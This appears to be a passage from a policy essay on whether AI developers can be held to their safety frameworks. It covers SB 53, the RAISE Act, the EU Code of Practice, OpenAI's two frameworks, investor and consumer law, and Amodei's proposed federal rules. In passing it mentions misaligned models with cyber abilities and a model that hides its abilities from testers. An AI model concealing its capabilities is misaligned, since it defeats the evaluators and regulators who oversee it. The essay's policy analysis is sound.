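OpenAI may have described its intention correctly. But a company that can be penalised for breaking a clear rule, and can defend itself when the rule is ambiguous, has a reason to write ambiguous rules. Requiring companies to follow their own frameworks works best when someone else sets a minimum for what those frameworks must contain.

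New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, takes a similar approach to California's and allows penalties of up to $3 million for repeated violations. Illinois's SB 315 adds independent audits, which can find breaches that outsiders would miss and so make the duty to comply harder to evade. But an audit of compliance can't stop a developer from rewriting a rule beforehand. The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook* reports that Anthropic backed all three measures.

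The European Union requires more of developers that sign the safety chapter of its Code of Practice for general-purpose AI. They must keep their frameworks at least "state-of-the-art" and record in a changelog how and why they changed them. They must send the regulator an unredacted copy of each update within five business days of confirming it. They must also reassess their frameworks every year, or sooner if they have reason to think they are no longer adequate.

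The "state-of-the-art" standard makes a framework harder to weaken because a developer could follow every procedure for updating it and still fall short if the new text is too weak. The standard is also flexible, since a developer can replace an old method with a better one. But if all the leading developers loosen their frameworks together, they may be able to argue that the state of the art is now less strict.

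Signing the code is voluntary, but it is a recognised way to show compliance with the EU's AI Act, which is binding. Fines for general-purpose models can reach 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover. For Anthropic, with $35 billion in revenue for the year to September 2026, that would be just over $1 billion. A fine of that size could outweigh the profit from releasing a model a few weeks early, if the company expected the regulator to impose it.

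### Why each company has two frameworks

Anthropic and OpenAI now each keep a legal compliance document alongside their voluntary framework. Anthropic's is the Frontier Compliance Framework, which its *voluntary commitments* lists under the same heading as the Responsible Scaling Policy. OpenAI's is the *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026. It serves as the company's official framework under SB 53 and as a public summary of the framework that the EU code requires.

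Companies have good reasons to keep their voluntary safety frameworks separate from the documents they publish to comply with the law. SB 53 defines catastrophic risk to include a single incident that kills more than 50 people or does $1 billion in damage. Anthropic's policy uses the same term for far worse outcomes, such as threats to human existence, and the company wants to keep the policy focused on the risks it considers most important. OpenAI wants to experiment with its Preparedness Framework and go beyond the law in some areas. A company that combined the two documents would have to rewrite its research priorities whenever a legislature changed a definition.

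But the two documents do not contain the same promises, as OpenAI's show:

| Subject | Preparedness Framework, version 2 | Frontier Governance Framework |
|---|---|---|
| Scale of harm | Death or grave injury of thousands, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage | Includes more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage from one incident |
| Harmful manipulation | No category | A category, but the approach "remains exploratory" |
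| Model that can break into many hardened critical systems by itself | Critical: halt development until OpenAI has specified sufficient safeguards | Tier 3: no specific duty to halt |
| Misaligned models with strong cyber abilities | Safeguards before large-scale internal use | No specific rule tied to cyber abilities |
| Changes | Safety Advisory Group recommends, leadership decides | Legal staff oversee the process; two boards or their committees see material updates |

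The compliance document covers more kinds of harm than the Preparedness Framework, and much smaller disasters. In it, OpenAI also promises not to deploy a model if the remaining risk is unacceptable. But it omits both the firmest rule in the Preparedness Framework and the rule at the centre of the dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex. Because OpenAI named the new document as its official framework, the clearest legal duty to comply does not seem to cover those two rules.

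The compliance document and the Preparedness Framework may not be completely separate. The compliance document refers readers to the Preparedness Framework for details of how OpenAI decides on deployment, and OpenAI (2026) calls that framework the foundation of its approach. If OpenAI falsely claimed to be following it, that could still count as a misleading statement under SB 53. But a duty to describe the framework accurately is different from a duty to follow it, so a company that openly departed from its voluntary framework would be in a much stronger legal position than one that openly violated its official one.

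The split also affects what each document is likely to contain. Lawyers have reason to keep the compliance document close to what the company is certain it can do, so OpenAI writes, for example, that it "may solicit" advice from outside experts. Staff can be more ambitious in the voluntary framework because missing a commitment there has fewer consequences. OpenAI must submit material updates to its compliance document to a committee of its foundation's board and to the board of its Irish company, and must publish its reasons within 30 days. But the boards receive the updates "for oversight", which is weaker than a duty to approve them.

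Mowshowitz complains that Anthropic has shown it will write one submission for the law and another "for real". He worries that developers could do the same with any risk assessment a new law required. Legislators could write the most important duties into the law and leave companies free to promise more. If they instead made every published safety commitment enforceable, companies would probably delete the ambitious ones.

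### What investors and customers could sue over

Anthropic's stock market listing gave a large new group of investors the power to sue it. They can claim damages if they lose money because a prospectus contains a materially false or misleading statement. The State of AI argues that this changed the meaning of Anthropic's warnings. Talking about existential risk had helped the brand, but the company can be held legally liable for the warnings in a prospectus.

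Much of the prospectus's safety language preserves the company's freedom. NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday* reports that Anthropic regularly makes judgement calls about whether a model is safe enough to release. The company does not guarantee that its safeguards will be adequate or that it will correctly identify which abilities to restrict. Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI* reports a further warning that models may develop too quickly for the company to put adequate safety measures in place. An investor who read this could hardly claim that Anthropic had promised to hold back every dangerous model.

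The prospectus also makes it easier for Anthropic to be careful. Anthropic warns in it that the company's structure may lead to decisions that conflict with investors' short-term or long-term financial interests. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so its directors must balance those interests against its public purpose. The warning and the directors' duty would both help defend a costly pause against a shareholder lawsuit. But Mowshowitz notes that Anthropic also tells investors it will lose to its competitors unless it succeeds in using AI to improve AI. Shareholders who bought on that basis would not welcome a long wait at the AI research threshold.

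Securities law is a poor way to enforce a safety commitment because it compensates investors for losses. If Anthropic weakened its policy and the share price rose, shareholders would have nothing to recover, even if everyone else was less safe. An open revision also isn't a false statement, so the law doesn't interfere with it. The threat of a lawsuit is still useful, mainly because it should stop the company from claiming to follow a rule it has quietly abandoned.

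Consumer law has the same limit, with one exception. The US Federal Trade Commission can act against companies that deceive their customers. In 2004 it brought a case against Gateway Learning, which sold the Hooked on Phonics reading programme. The company had promised not to share customers' personal information, then rented it to marketers and revised its privacy policy. The commission objected to the company applying the new policy to information that customers had provided under the old one.

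So a company can sometimes be held to an earlier promise even after changing its policy. But Gateway's customers had handed over something specific because they relied on the promise. Few people pay for a chatbot because its maker promised to pause training, and the people most at risk from a dangerous model may not be customers at all.

### Rules that a developer can't rewrite

Legal requirements are harder for a developer to weaken because it can't amend them on its own. Anthropic mostly supported transparency laws until June 2026, when it proposed that Congress go further. Its plan, as The Decoder describes it, would cover only developers that train models with more than 10²⁵ computing operations and also have at least $500 million in AI revenue or spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research. They would have to publish a framework, issue a risk report at least every six months, and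 hire an independent evaluator. A government agency could block or withdraw a model that posed an unacceptable risk.

On November 30, Amodei set out a broader proposal with five principles. Mynavi News gives the fullest account:

- **Risk assessment.** Developers would have to assess risks when they begin training a new frontier model or using it internally, as well as when they release it. They would also disclose serious incidents.
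- **Testing and auditing.** A government agency or an approved third party would test models and audit developers. Regulators could block the release, training or internal use of a model that posed an unacceptable risk.
- **Embedded evaluators.** Independent evaluators would have access similar to an employee's, so that they could check how safeguards work in practice.
- **A wait before self-improvement.** Developers would wait about 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to improve its successor. The regulator could extend the wait.
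- **Standards that rise with capability.** Once a model reached a given level of ability, regulators could stop its training or deployment if its safeguards did not match.

The last principle closely resembles the if-then commitment that Anthropic dropped in February, but a regulator would enforce it and it would apply to competitors too. This fits Anthropic's argument that it could not keep such a commitment alone. Outsiders can test that argument by watching whether the company supports a strict version once Congress starts writing one.

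Parts of the proposal would make rules easier to tighten than to loosen. The regulator could lengthen the wait, and Amodei wants federal law to set a minimum that states could exceed in most areas. Companies would also remain liable for harm they caused by failing to take reasonable care, even if they had obeyed the regulations. A developer that knew of a danger the regulator had missed would therefore have reason to do more than the regulations required.

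These rules would still have gaps. Mowshowitz supports them but asks who would judge the risk assessments, and suspects that a determined company could satisfy any written requirement on paper. The power to block a model matters more than the paperwork, because a company can't get past a refusal by writing a better report. But the agency would need staff who understand frontier models, and enough independence to refuse a rich, politically connected company.

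A mistake in a law can also last longer than one in a company policy. Sixty days may be too long for a model that researchers can understand in two weeks, and far too short for one that hides its abilities. Congress could reduce this problem by putting the purpose and the power to block in the statute and letting an agency set the tests and technical standards, which it could revise after public notice.

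Some legislators want a rule with much less room for revision. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026) reports that Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have proposed a permanent ban on AI that exceeds human abilities. "Blog posts are nice. Laws are better," Casar wrote in response to Amodei. Amodei opposes a ban because he thinks that developers can build such systems safely and that authoritarian states might build them first. Under a ban, companies would have no thresholds to adjust or assessments to slant, except over what counts as superintelligent. A ban would also be the hardest of these measures to correct if Amodei turned out to be right, although a later Congress could repeal it.
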